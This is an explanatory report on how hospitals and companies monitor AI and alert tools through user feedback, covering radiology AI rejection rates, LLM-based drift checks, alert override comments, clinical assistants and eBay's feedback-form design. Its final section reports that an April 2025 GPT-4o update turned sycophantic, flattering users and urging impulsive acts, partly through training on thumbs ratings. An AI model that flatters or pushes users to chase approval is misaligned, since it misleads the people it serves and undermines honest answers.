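The AI may have improved, the radiologists may have learned that its findings were usually right, or they may have become too ready to accept them. Each change would reduce the rejection rate, but the three would have different effects on correct and incorrect findings.

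| Explanation | Share of the AI's positive findings that are false | Radiologists' rejection of false findings | Radiologists' rejection of real clots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better AI | Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Learning | Unchanged | Unchanged | Falls |
| Deference | Unchanged | Falls | Falls |

To fill in this table, experts would have to decide which findings were false. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues did not have experts do this, so their data provide only indirect evidence.

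The paper says that the tool's interface improved during the study but its "core functionality remained consistent". This is only weak evidence that the AI didn't improve, because an update can make software more accurate without changing what it does. A simple check would be to compare how often the AI found a clot each year. If radiologists accepted 70 of every 100 positive findings in the first year, and the AI then improved only by dropping false ones, it would have to flag about a fifth fewer scans for acceptance to reach 88% (70 of about 80). The paper gives only an average for the whole period, 10.7% of scans, and no yearly figures.

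The number of clots that radiologists reported is some evidence for a better AI. If the AI kept flagging the same share of scans and radiologists accepted 18 more of every 100 findings, they should have diagnosed clots in nearly 2 percentage points more of all scans. That would be a large rise on a rate of about 10%, and the researchers saw no discernible change. But a change in patients could have hidden it. Emergency patients made up 56% of scans before the AI and 75% afterwards, and at Northwell they were less likely than inpatients to have a clot. (The change in patients doesn't explain the fall in rejections, which also appears among emergency scans alone.)

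The accuracy of similar tools suggests learning instead. *Long-term Real-world Performance of a Pulmonary Embolism Detection and Re-prioritization Algorithm* (Xi, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that finds 80% of clots and correctly clears 99% of scans without one. On 1,000 scans with 100 clots, it would produce 80 correct positive findings and nine false ones, so a radiologist who was always right would reject about 10% of the positive findings. If the AI in the rejection study was equally good, radiologists were wrong to reject many of its findings in the first year, and 12% is close to the ideal. But a near-ideal rate doesn't prove that radiologists reject the right findings. Someone who accepted every false finding and rejected a similar number of real clots would have the same rate.

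Follow-up scans can sometimes show whether the AI or the radiologist was right, but there were too few here. When radiologists had rejected the AI's finding and the patient had another scan within 30 days, the AI and the radiologist both found a clot on the second scan in 30.8% of cases and both found none in 65.4%. These percentages are consistent with a group of just 26 patients, eight of whom had a clot on the second scan. Some of those clots may have formed after the first scan, and doctors probably rescanned the patients they were most worried about. The results also aren't split by year, so they can't be used to test for learning.

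The researchers also recorded how often each radiologist hovered the mouse pointer over the AI's preview image. Radiologists who hovered least and those who hovered most both rejected about 19% of findings, while a group in between rejected 9%. If careless acceptance were common, those who hovered least might be expected to reject the fewest. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that they instead ignored the AI and relied on their own judgement, while those who hovered most examined its evidence and found reasons to reject its findings. But hovering is a poor measure of attention, because radiologists had nearly always opened the scan before the alert arrived and could study the images without touching the preview.

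Differences between radiologists are also hard to interpret. By the fifth year, the median radiologist rejected none of the AI's positive findings, while the 5% who rejected the most still rejected about half or more. Much of this gap could be chance rather than a split between people who trust the AI and people who don't. A typical radiologist in the study read about five of these scans a month and would see around seven positive findings a year. Someone who rejects 12% of findings in the long run would reject none in about 40% of such years. A department would need several years of data on most radiologists to identify those who habitually reject the AI's findings.

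The death rates don't show whether any deference to the AI did harm. The researchers describe mortality as roughly unchanged, although deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% of patients before the AI to 5.1% afterwards. The later period includes the COVID-19 pandemic and more emergency patients, so the rise is not good evidence against the AI. The figures also don't show that radiologists' growing agreement with it was safe.

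Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues mention that hospitals may also encourage radiologists to go along with the AI for fear of missed diagnoses and lawsuits. The pattern may not be unique to this health system, since Williams and colleagues found that the odds of disagreement at Northwell fell by 8% each quarter. On the published evidence, some learning seems likely, but it could easily have happened alongside deference. To tell the two apart, experts who saw neither the AI's result nor the original report could re-read a few hundred scans that the AI marked positive from each of the first two years.

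### Language models as readers

Comparing reports by hand is slow. Geraldine Dean's team timed the task on the 100,000 scans from the neurological tool mentioned earlier. According to Balci, a process assisted by a language model took three days, while people working without the model had not finished after 64 days.

Language models make mistakes, so a hospital should test them before using them to judge another AI. Researchers at Emory University did both. *Evaluation of Llama2 and Llama3* (Dapamede, Khosravi and colleagues, 2024) compared the models' reading of reports on pulmonary embolism and brain haemorrhage with labels assigned by people. In *Beyond FDA Clearance* (2024), the team then used a language model to check two commercial AI tools on 8,966 lung scans and 14,637 head scans. AuntMinnie's news report *CMIMI* gives the tools a combined sensitivity of 93% and specificity of 92.3%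 (the share of scans without the condition that a tool correctly clears). These figures treat the language model's reading of the radiologist's report as the truth. An AI tool would therefore be counted as wrong if it correctly contradicted a report, or if it agreed with a report that the language model had misread.

Aidoc, which sells AI for detecting pulmonary embolism, has published a summary of a study that used the method for continuous monitoring. A language model read the reports on 11,999 scans taken between April 2023 and June 2024, and its reading differed from the AI's output on 373 (3.1%). In 111 of these, the AI had found a clot and the language model read the report as saying there was none. In the other 262, the language model read the report as describing a clot and the AI had found none.

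The system also recorded whether the radiologist had engaged with the AI's result. In 29 of the 111 cases the radiologist had not, and the system raised an alert. Reviewers found that four of these patients had a clot that would otherwise have gone unreported. This is a good use of a usage log, because it distinguishes radiologists who looked at the AI's finding and rejected it from those who never opened it and may have missed something. The other 25 alerts didn't lead to a new clot, which seems acceptable for finding four.

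The study counted drift as a discrepancy rate that stayed above a 95% confidence interval, the range chance would normally produce, for seven days in a row. This rule would hardly ever detect drift if it were applied to raw daily counts, because the study had only about 26 scans and less than one discrepancy a day. Even if the discrepancy rate tripled, a day with few or no discrepancies would almost always interrupt the run before it reached seven. The team presumably averaged the rate over a longer period, though this isn't in the summary.

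Aidoc reports that a fall of 2% to 3% in the AI's specificity led to two or three times as many discrepancies, a change the system could detect in about three weeks. Some rise is expected, because nearly 90% of the scans had no clot. False findings on another 2% to 3% of those would add 210 to 320 discrepancies to the original 373. That is a little less than double, and the summary doesn't explain its larger figure. A fall in sensitivity would be much harder to detect. Only 1,285 patients had a clot, so missing another 2% to 3% of them would add at most 39 discrepancies, a rise of about 10%. The radiologist would also miss some of those clots, and these would produce no discrepancy. A hospital using this method will therefore usually notice extra false alarms long before extra missed clots, which are more dangerous.

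The summary doesn't give the language model's error rate in reading reports. Even a low rate would matter because the AI and the radiologist usually agree, so nearly every misreading creates a false discrepancy. If the language model misread 1% of the reports, it would create about 120 false discrepancies, almost a third of the total. Reviewers can catch these by opening the report, though this takes time. They won't catch a misreading that hides a real disagreement, for example when the AI misses a clot, the radiologist reports it, and the language model reads the report as negative.

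The discrepancy rate may also jump even though the AI has not changed, because the hospital has switched to a newer language model or radiologists have adopted a new report template. To tell the difference, the hospital could keep a few hundred reports that people have already classified, add examples of any new template, and test the language model on them after every such change.

Language models can also read reports written before an AI tool was in use. Radiology Partners, a US radiology practice, does this to test a tool before deploying it, according to Radiology Business' *How Radiology Partners is using large language models to monitor AI deployment*. These older reports also help with monitoring, because the tool can't have influenced the radiologists who wrote them. If the AI and the radiologists disagree much less often once the tool is in use, and the tool and the patients haven't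 changed, the drop gives a rough idea of how much the AI has affected what radiologists report.

Dean's team made the only direct comparison between reports and buttons in these accounts, and found that a language model's figures came closer than the button data to the judgement of four radiologists. The model had the simple task of extracting whether each AI output and each report indicated a clot. Balci gives no exact figures, so the size of the advantage is unknown. The result is still plausible, because the report determines the patient's treatment and the radiologist has a strong reason to get it right, whereas a mistaken click has no immediate consequence.

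Dean cautioned that hospitals must be confident the method is safe and ethical before they use it widely. The radiologist's report also leaves out much of what a developer would want to know. A radiologist may report that there is no clot without mentioning the AI, so the hospital still has to ask whether the radiologist thought the AI had mistaken a blurred vessel for a clot or never saw the alert.

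## Ratings, reasons and comments in hospital record systems

The teams that run electronic health records, the software in which hospital staff read and write patients' notes, have long asked clinicians why they reject a computer's advice. The software shows an alert when a patient's data meet fixed conditions, for example when someone with heart disease has no beta blocker (a drug that slows the heart) on the medication list. People write the rules for these alerts, which use no machine learning. But clinicians can accept, override or complain about them, as they can with newer tools, and hospitals have kept what clinicians wrote.

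### What irritated comments revealed

When clinicians override an alert, they can often type a comment. Hospitals keep these comments mainly for audit. At Partners HealthCare, the Boston hospital group now called Mass General Brigham, a student researcher noticed by chance that some were angry. One comment on the beta blocker alert was "you are stupid". In other comments, clinicians objected that the patient already took a beta blocker, in at least one case carvedilol. The alert had missed carvedilol because the drug database lists it under "alpha/beta blockers", a class the rule left out.

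In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) tested whether comments on alerts could expose faulty rules. Over nearly two years, 282 rules produced at least one alert, and 120 of them drew ten or more comments. For each of the 120, a reviewer read up to 50 comments and checked them against patients' records and the rule's logic. Sixty-two rules were broken, meaning that at least one alert appeared contrary to the rule's stated conditions. Another 13 ignored something important in the patient's record. These 75 rules make up 27% of the 282, but one misfire was enough to count a rule as broken, so the figure doesn't show what share of alerts were wrong.

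The researchers then tried to rank the 120 rules so that the faulty ones came first. Ranking by how often users commented did slightly worse than chance, putting 8 faulty rules in the top 20 when a random order would put about 12 there. Ranking by a list of words and punctuation that suggest irritation put 16 there, and a statistical classifier trained on hand-labelled comments put 17. The test somewhat favoured these last two methods, because the reviewer had found the faults by reading comments from the same collection. Still, only the wording of the comments helped to identify faulty rules, so counting clicks on a wrong-output button may not reveal which rules are faulty.

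Comments can also expose a rule that has been broken since its first day, which a chart of alert volume may miss because the number of alerts can stay steady. Comments are less likely to expose a rule that fails to produce alerts, because users have nothing to override. Aaron and colleagues did not investigate the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments, and some of those rules were probably broken too.

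### Two ways to answer an alert

Mass General Brigham and Vanderbilt University Medical Center later began reading these comments daily. *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) reports the results for rule-based alerts, excluding medication warnings and predictive models. The paper gives the period as 30 months, but its dates, January 2019 to June 2022, span 41 months.

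Each alert had a smiling, a neutral and a frowning face. Clicking one opened a browser window with a comment box and sent along the alert and patient details, so the user didn't have to enter them. A user who overrode an alert could also type a comment in the alert itself.

| | Mass General Brigham | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts shown | 21,334,937 | 26,127,233 |
| Ratings by face | 6,028 (0.03% of alerts) | 767 (0.003%) |
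| Positive / neutral / negative | 26% / 15% / 59% | 14% / 5% / 80% |
| Comments left with a rating | 2,033 | 606 |
| Override comments | 393,444 (1.8% of alerts) | 229,826 (0.9%) |

The percentages probably understate how willing people were to respond, because users may never have noticed many of the alerts. More than half of the alerts at Vanderbilt, for example, appeared without interrupting the user. The paper also doesn't give the number of overrides, so readers can't calculate what share came with a comment.

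Users left about 190 override comments for every comment attached to a rating at Mass General Brigham, and about 380 at Vanderbilt. Rubins and colleagues suggest that the override box fits better into users' work, because they are already dealing with the alert and have just chosen a reason for dismissing it. However, many override comments, such as "Patient discharging today", justify a decision rather than give feedback on the alert. In a sample of 200 comments, half left with overrides and half with ratings, about a third gave a clinical reason for an exception or accepted the alert. Comments left with ratings more often pointed to something that needed to change.

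Vanderbilt's ratings may look more negative partly because of how the hospital stored them. Its system was supposed to keep a rating only if the user added a comment, though with 767 ratings and 606 comments, it apparently didn't always do so. If unhappy users are more likely to explain themselves, this rule discards more smiles than frowns. Other differences between the two organisations could also explain the gap.

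At both organisations, the team immediately receives an email with each comment left with a rating and the user's name. A specialist reads the patient's chart, tests the rule, contacts the user if necessary and tries to reply with the outcome. For override comments, a program screens them for signs of irritation before the team receives them in a daily email. At Mass General Brigham, reading them takes about an hour each working day, plus half an hour for cases that need a closer look. Based on the study's dates, that is roughly 450 comments a day, or eight seconds each. This is feasible because override comments are short, averaging 25 characters in Aaron and colleagues' study.

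Neither team investigated face ratings without comments, because they couldn't tell whether the user disliked the alert or was fed up with the whole record system. At Mass General Brigham, this ruled out about two-thirds of the ratings.

### From comment to repair

Rubins and colleagues describe four cases, one of which involved an alert for anaesthetists. The alert was meant to appear when a patient due for an anaesthetic was taking a monoamine oxidase inhibitor, a type of antidepressant that can interact with drugs used in anaesthesia. While documenting the alert, a member of staff changed the rule to cover every adult, which made it easier to take a screenshot, and the change accidentally went into the live system. Within minutes of the clinics opening, users began leaving negative ratings that called the alert inappropriate. The team found and corrected the rule within four hours, by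 which time the alert had appeared in 2,042 patient encounters. It now appears in about 1.5 encounters a day.

The team received a report of the same fault through the help desk only later, so the rating links saved time. The links were probably not the only way to catch it, since both organisations monitor alert counts and a jump that large would also show up there.

The second case depended much more on a user's comment. An alert warned anaesthetists when a patient about to have heart bypass surgery had not received a beta blocker in the previous 24 hours. One user overrode it with the comment "already received beta blocker". The reviewer found in the chart that the patient had received carvedilol twice in that time, and that the drug was missing from the alert's list of beta blockers, much as it had been from the alert in the earlier study. After the team added it, the alert appeared 97%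 less often, which suggests that nearly all the earlier warnings had been false. A count of overrides could have suggested that anaesthetists were ignoring a useful reminder, and a frowning-face rating would not have shown that carvedilol was missing.

In the third case, an organisation introduced sepsis alerts, and users constantly objected that their patients did not have sepsis. The team decided that the main problem was a lack of explanation, and rewrote the alerts to show the risk factors, vital signs and laboratory values behind each one. The alerts appeared at the same rate as before, and clinicians seemed to find them better. But the paper doesn't report how many of the patients had sepsis, so the users may have been right, and the team may only have made inaccurate alerts easier to understand.

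Rubins and colleagues chose the cases as illustrations and did not count how many comments led to a repair. Their study shows that comments can expose faults, but not how many a team must read to find one.

### A language-model assistant in Brussels

The same kind of form now appears in AI tools. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant inside the record system of Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels. Staff type a question about a patient, and a language model answers it using the patient's documents and lists its sources.

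According to the paper's methods section, clinicians could score each answer from 1 to 10, select preset reasons such as hallucination (made-up content), irrelevance or omission, and add a comment. The results section reports only thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The project team sorts reported incidents as they arrive and reviews them at monthly meetings, giving priority to serious problems such as incorrect clinical reasoning. A dashboard combines usage, response times and error rates with users' comments and the answers they flagged.

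In a one-month pilot, 28 senior physicians held 482 conversations with the assistant. They rated 47 of 815 answers (5.8%), 25 positively and 22 negatively. The hospital then opened the assistant to its physicians, nurses and students. Between May and October 2025, 1,028 people sent it 20,225 messages but rated only 190 answers (less than 1%), 90 positively and 100 negatively.

Griot and colleagues offer four explanations for the low response in the pilot:

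- Clinicians on busy wards had little time, and rating an answer competed with caring for patients.
- Silence cost nothing, because users could carry on without rating.
- Many answers were good enough that users saw no reason to endorse them.
- Choosing a reason took an extra click, and a comment took typing as well.

All four explanations are plausible, but the researchers didn't test them by asking users or trying different forms. They also don't account for the later fall, since the pilot physicians were busy and free to stay silent too. Griot and colleagues suggest that feedback was higher in the pilot because the physicians were volunteers, who may have been unusually keen, and knew that researchers were watching.

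The third explanation would skew the feedback towards complaints, because users have something to say about a bad answer but can move on to their next task after an adequate one. By the paper's count, 13 of the 18 comments came with a negative vote, which fits this pattern. Physicians also skipped the preset reasons for 60% of positive votes but only 27% of negative ones.

The almost even split in votes doesn't show how many answers were bad, because users may be more likely to vote on bad answers than good ones. Suppose the assistant gave 20,000 answers across the hospital and all 190 votes were accurate. If a tenth of the answers were bad, users voted on 5% of the bad ones (100 of 2,000) and 0.5% of the good ones (90 of 18,000). If half were bad, the same votes covered about 1% of each. Morandi and Viswanathan identified this difficulty in chatbot ratings.

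Feedback can also be missing for an entire type of task. The pilot physicians used the assistant to draft notes in 73 conversations and gave no feedback on any of them.

### What a vote, a reason and a comment add

Griot and colleagues published all 47 responses from the pilot, with the comments translated from French. Here are seven, with the comments paraphrased.

| Vote | Preset reason | Comment |
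|---|---|---|
| Up | Accurate information | The answer suggests protecting the patient from osteoporosis, but her drug, tamoxifen, strengthens bone |
| Up | None | The answer misreports the eye operation described in a letter |
| Down | Factual error | The family doctor is missing |
| Down | Omission | Gives the name of the family doctor |
| Down | Other | The information is incomplete |
| Down | Hallucination | The notes don't mention that doctors considered palliative care, although they did |
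| Down | None | The system is amazing but has no access to the patient's cancer history |

A count of votes would include the first two answers as successes, although both physicians described a mistake. The physicians may have found the answers useful overall, so a positive vote is poor evidence that an answer is entirely correct.

The preset reasons narrow the complaint, but users apply them inconsistently. Two physicians who apparently had the same problem with the family doctor chose different reasons, and a third chose "other" for incomplete information although "omission" was on the list. With so few responses, errors like these could easily change which problem looks most common.

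A comment can also show where the fault lies. Physicians chose "omission" as the reason six times, and a developer who saw only that might rewrite the model's instructions. In one of those cases, the physician added that the assistant seemed unable to see pathology reports. The team found that the hospital's system had not indexed pathology results correctly, so the model could not have included them.

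How useful preset reasons are depends heavily on who wrote the list. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) covers an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 742 times and had to pick from five reasons. In 650 cases they chose to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. These choices show what the clinician planned to do next, but not whether the recommendation was right. The list had no option for disagreeing with the recommendation, so clinicians who disagreed had to say so in a comment.

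Longer lists can also fail. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) covers about 4.2 million overridden alerts in two Saudi hospitals, where users had a menu of eleven reasons. They gave no reason for 38% of overrides, a problem that also arises in child welfare screening. For another 43% they chose "physician approved override", which explains little. Users typed a comment in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those comments were nonsense, such as a single repeated letter. People who want to dismiss an alert will apparently type anything that closes it, which is a reason not to make comments compulsory.

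A vote takes one click, and a computer can count it. A preset reason takes another click, and someone has to write the list and keep it up to date. A comment takes the user longer, and someone has to read it, perhaps with access to the patient's chart. Free text also carries risks. Rubins and colleagues found that some users typed their passwords into the override box. Others left clinical messages there, for example that a patient's metal implant was safe for an MRI scan, apparently expecting the scanning staff to see them, but the staff never received them.

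A sensible design would begin with optional comments and use the first few hundred to write a short list of reasons, including one for disagreement. It would also keep the comment box open after positive votes, since some outputs that receive them contain errors.

### Newer record systems

Language models could reduce the work of reading comments. Vanderbilt users wrote 85,886 alert comments in one year. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) had two physicians and GPT-4 separately summarise 3,919 comments on eight alerts. Five experts then rated the summaries without knowing their source. They rated GPT-4's summaries 3.4 out of 5 for completeness and the physicians' 2.7, and gave both 4.5 for accuracy.

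These summaries group the main reasons for overriding an alert, which helps a team decide what most users want changed. They may be less useful for finding a rare fault. In the carvedilol case, a single comment led to the repair, and a summary of several hundred comments could easily omit it. A team could reduce this risk by also asking the model to list every comment that claims the alert contains a factual error.

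Reducing the effort of reading comments doesn't persuade more people to write them. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. At the University of California, San Francisco, physicians could leave written feedback on each draft, but did so for only 467 of 50,123 encounters (0.93%). Of the 470 physicians, 55 left any feedback, and one of them wrote 151 of the comments.

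One user who comments often can skew the feedback. When the researchers sorted the safety-related comments by topic, the second-largest group concerned sleep medicine, apparently because of a single sleep specialist, so the software may be no worse at sleep medicine than at anything else. The largest group, 72 comments on wrong drug names, doses and instructions, is still a good reason to check how drafts handle medication.

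Favourable ratings can coexist with many errors. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, a Stanford assistant that answers questions about a patient's record. About 5% of its users give feedback, and two-thirds of that feedback is positive. (The 5% is a share of users, so it can't be compared with the share of answers rated in Brussels.) The team also checked 719 summaries against the patients' records and found an average of 2.33 claims per summary that the record either contradicted or didn't support. Many of these may have been minor, and a summary can be useful despite them, but the team couldn't have learned how common they were from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone.

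ChatEHR also performs fixed tasks, such as identifying patients who might benefit from hospice care. Clinicians record whether they agree with its suggestions as part of this work, and they agreed with 81% of the hospice suggestions they gave feedback on. The team adds these verdicts to the cases it uses to test the system. This is efficient because clinicians have to consider the patients anyway. But if a clinician defers to a wrong suggestion, a wrong answer enters the test, and the system will later score well for repeating it. A second clinician who hasn't seen the AI's suggestion should check some of the verdicts.

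Some developers treat a change in the mix of feedback as evidence that the system has improved. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for Canvas Medical, describe the company's note-writing product in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*. Between September and December, the share of feedback that reported errors fell from 79% to 30%, while positive comments rose from 14% to 45%. The team attributes the change to its repairs. For example, after a clinician complained that a patient's account of her father's psychiatric problems appeared in the note as her own, the team traced the error to vague instructions for telling speakers apart, rewrote them and switched to better speech recognition. Such complaints then became rarer.

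The repair is convincing, but the overall trend is weak evidence. The paper covers only 107 pieces of feedback, and the monthly percentages are consistent with as few as 14 in September and 20 in December. It doesn't report how many people used the product each month or how many of them responded. Frustrated users may have stopped commenting or stopped using the product. Changes of this kind also made little difference in the company's own tests on 823 cases, where versions with new prompts and output formats scored around 84%, about the same as the original. The score rose to 95% when the company switched to newer language models.

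### Whether replies bring more reports

Rubins and colleagues try to answer everyone who leaves a comment with a rating, and they report that users are often grateful. Users who get an answer seem likely to report more problems. One radiologist interviewed by Chow and colleagues made a similar point about telling users what came of their feedback. But both accounts come from the people who reply, and neither includes a comparison with users who got no reply.

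The published totals don't show whether replying to users encourages them to comment again. At Mass General Brigham, 1,128 users left 2,033 comments with their ratings, about 1.8 each. Replies may have encouraged some people to write again, or a few frequent complainers may have written many of the comments while everyone else wrote once. Griot and colleagues describe how their team reviews feedback but don't mention replying to users, so the fall in ratings in Brussels doesn't answer the question either.

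A hospital could test whether personal replies encourage people to comment again. It would investigate every comment as usual, but randomly choose which first-time commenters receive a personal reply and which receive only an automatic acknowledgement, then count how many in each group write again within a year. If 30% write again without a personal reply and 40% do so with one, the hospital would need about 360 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Recruiting them at the rate Mass General Brigham gained commenters would take a little over two years, so several hospitals would do better to run the test together.

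Replying to users can be worthwhile even if it doesn't bring in more reports. In the last of the four cases, a user at a small community hospital complained about an alert that asked doctors to assign each patient to a "primary team". The complaint didn't explain the problem, so the reviewers contacted the user and learned that the hospital was too small to use such teams. The alert appeared for every patient there and could never be useful, so the reviewers switched it off with the agreement of the hospital's leaders.

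## Feedback forms in consumer generative AI

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in the Brussels and Stanford assistants resemble those in consumer products, and consumers complained about such buttons before chatbots became popular. In *A Method and Analysis to Elicit User-reported Problems in Intelligent Everyday Applications*, Eiband, Völkel and colleagues (2020) collected 45,448 reviews from 2018 of Facebook, Netflix, Google Maps and Google Assistant. They used software to pick out the negative reviews and group them by topic, then described the main problems to 286 people in a survey.

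Netflix replaced its star ratings with a thumbs up or down. Many people wanted the stars back because the two options gave them no way to rate a film as mediocre. One survey participant was so frustrated that they stopped rating films. Google Maps users complained that nothing changed after they sent corrections. One reviewer had asked Google several times to fix a map that put their home on another continent.

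The survey participants were mostly young, and many were recruited through university mailing lists, so their answers don't show how common these complaints were. But the answers suggest that a poor form can reduce the feedback it collects. Users may submit fewer ratings because they are fed up with the form, rather than because they are happier with the product.

### How 32 products ask for feedback

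Generative AI products, which write text or make images on request, have mostly kept the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) worked with the online marketplace eBay on *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*. Of the 40 products they examined, 32 let users give feedback on the AI, including ChatGPT, Claude, Amazon's shopping assistant and six of eBay's own features. They compared the 32 on 16 design dimensions, such as where the button was, which categories of complaint the form offered and whether users could withdraw feedback. They did at least part of this work in March 2025, so some of the forms have probably changed since.

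Frik and colleagues then asked 24 eBay staff, including designers, engineers and legal experts, to judge 12 of the products on 11 criteria. Each person rated three products on a four-point scale from "very well" to "very poorly", or about six ratings per product. The paper reports only that the forms in dedicated AI tools and those on shopping sites received a similar range of ratings. It doesn't give the scores, so readers can't tell which products did best or which faults were worst. The evaluators also watched videos of somebody using each form, so their ratings are poor evidence of whether they would have noticed the button themselves.

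Their written comments are more useful and largely agree with what the researchers found. Many feedback buttons were hard to find. Some appeared only when the user hovered over an answer or held a finger on it, and others were in a menu where people would expect settings. A few products accepted feedback on their website but not in their phone version.

The forms' wording was often unclear. Categories such as "Being lazy", "overactive refusal" and "text rendering" probably make sense to people who build AI models, but not to many customers. Evaluators also found it hard to tell "irrelevant" from "inaccurate", and some menus offered "Report" without explaining what users should report.

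Most forms gave users little reason to respond. For example, "Your feedback will help improve the model" describes a benefit to the company. Few forms explained who would read the feedback or what would happen to it. Some submitted the rating as soon as the user pressed the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, before showing any privacy notice.

Some of these faults would also distort complaint counts. Nearly all the products asked for negative feedback, but fewer asked for positive feedback, and fewer asked for as much detail about it. Some phone versions accepted only complaints, while the matching website accepted positive feedback too. If users moved from the website to the phone version, the share of negative feedback would rise even though the AI hadn't changed.

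When a feature produced both a written answer and a list of items for sale, people also disagreed about whether a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rated the answer, the list or the whole feature. Radiologists face the same problem when one "agree" button covers dozens of findings.

### The prototype, screen by screen

Frik and colleagues designed a clickable mock-up of a better form and tested it with 13 eBay customers in one-hour video calls. Each customer watched a clip of an AI feature, such as the tool that writes item descriptions. The researchers asked the customer to imagine a particular problem, such as an inaccurate or offensive result, and show how they would report it to eBay.

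The form's entry point was a pair of thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons. Everyone noticed the icons when they were below the AI's output, but some people missed them when they overlaid an image and blended into it. Adding a text label helped, and "Give feedback" was enough to show many testers that they could do more than vote.

Testers mostly preferred thumbs to the alternatives. One said a five-star scale had "too many shades of gray", and some couldn't tell how a flag differed from a thumbs-down. The Netflix users who wanted their stars back were rating films, which people enjoy to different degrees, whereas a customer reporting a false item description has less use for five levels.

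When they imagined a serious or technical problem, some testers skipped the thumbs buttons and looked for a way to report it or contact customer support. Thumbs ratings could therefore miss some of the worst errors. The final guidelines add a separate "Report a problem" option, so anyone monitoring the AI would have to combine the ratings with the reports.

Pressing thumbs-down opened a form headed "Share your thoughts", with eight categories of problem. Most testers didn't realise they could choose more than one, so the guidelines add "Choose all that apply". The categories also changed.

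| Category in the test | How testers responded | Recommendation after the test |
|---|---|---|
| "Stereotyping or bias", "Offensive or inappropriate", "Harmful or unsafe" | Often chose two together, and took "unsafe" to mean physical danger | "Offensive or biased" and "Inappropriate or harmful" |
| "Legal or copyright issue", "Privacy issue" | Doubted that they could judge either | "Potential legal, copyright, or privacy issue" |
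| "Not what I was looking for" | Several found it vague and thought the thumbs-down had already covered it | More specific options, such as "Left out important info" |
| No category for other problems | Several wanted one | "Other" at the end of the list |

The merged categories are easier for users but less informative for developers. Users could now choose "Offensive or biased" to report either an insulting description or a tool that writes worse descriptions for some groups of sellers, although these problems need different fixes.

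The form had a text box below the categories, labelled "Do you have any other feedback? (Optional)". Some testers thought it was only for problems missing from the list. The researchers changed the label to "Do you have any additional comments? (Optional)" and recommended a bigger box, because a small one suggested that eBay wanted a short answer.

Testers could submit a thumb vote without adding details. A few thought eBay should make the categories compulsory, but Frik and colleagues kept everything optional because users who think details are required may leave without even voting. They also advised in most cases against including a screenshot button. Most testers liked the idea, but many said they probably wouldn't use it.

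All the testers found the privacy notice clear, though some said they wouldn't normally read it. Many expected eBay to receive the AI's output and the exchange that led to it, but only two mentioned that it might also collect things they hadn't entered, such as their location or purchase history. One version had a switch for withholding the user's identity. Most testers weren't worried about being identified, and a few thought the switch was for requesting a reply. The guidelines recommend a short notice near the "Submit" button, with a link to a page specifically about feedback.

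**Confirmation.** After testers pressed "Send", the thumb turned solid and a thank-you message with an "Unsend" link appeared for about six seconds. Many testers didn't notice the link until the researchers pointed it out, and they disagreed about what pressing the solid thumb again would do. Under the guidelines, users can respond only once per output, and the thumbs are switched off afterwards. This also makes responses easier to count, because nobody can vote twice on the same output.

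### What the test leaves open

Thirteen people are enough to find common obstacles. If a fault affects one user in ten, there is about a 75% chance that at least one of the thirteen will encounter it. But the test is weak evidence about the quality of the data the form would collect, because the researchers told people that something had gone wrong and asked them to report it. This sets the noticing rate and the reporting rate in the earlier formula to 100%. Both are lower in normal use, and hospital staff rate very few outputs even when the buttons are in front of them.

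The researchers assigned each tester a known problem, so they could have measured one kind of accuracy by counting how often testers chose the matching category. They describe which categories confused people but don't report that count. With 13 testers and ten problems, it would have been a rough figure anyway.

eBay also had an interest in the result. It employed two of the four researchers, funded the other two, and edited the manuscript to remove confidential information. The outside researchers ran the customer tests and told the testers so, which should have made it easier to criticise the form.

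A company can benefit from a feedback form that makes customers feel heard even if nobody acts on what they write. Testers said a form designed for AI made them more confident that eBay would use their feedback, but their confidence isn't evidence that the feedback is accurate or that eBay will use it.

eBay plans to use a version of the form and could test it properly by showing the old form to half of its users and the new one to the other half. Experts would then check a random sample of the AI's outputs in each group. The new form would be better for monitoring if users reported a larger share of the errors without marking more correct outputs as wrong.

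### When thumbs became a training target

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a language model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their responses to prompts with several reward signals and making high-scoring responses more likely. These signals reflect factors such as whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT.

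The update also changed other things, such as how the model used memory and recent data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem. The thumbs ratings were therefore one likely cause among several, and OpenAI's account includes no experiment that separates their effects.

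Thumbs ratings also helped the update pass its checks. Before the release, OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, their preferences between answers and how they used the product. These users seemed to like the model. The automated tests generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

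OpenAI completed the release on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday. It monitored user feedback, among other things, that weekend, so feedback also helped to expose the fault. OpenAI doesn't specify what kind of feedback this was, and written complaints could easily have revealed a problem that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had not shown.

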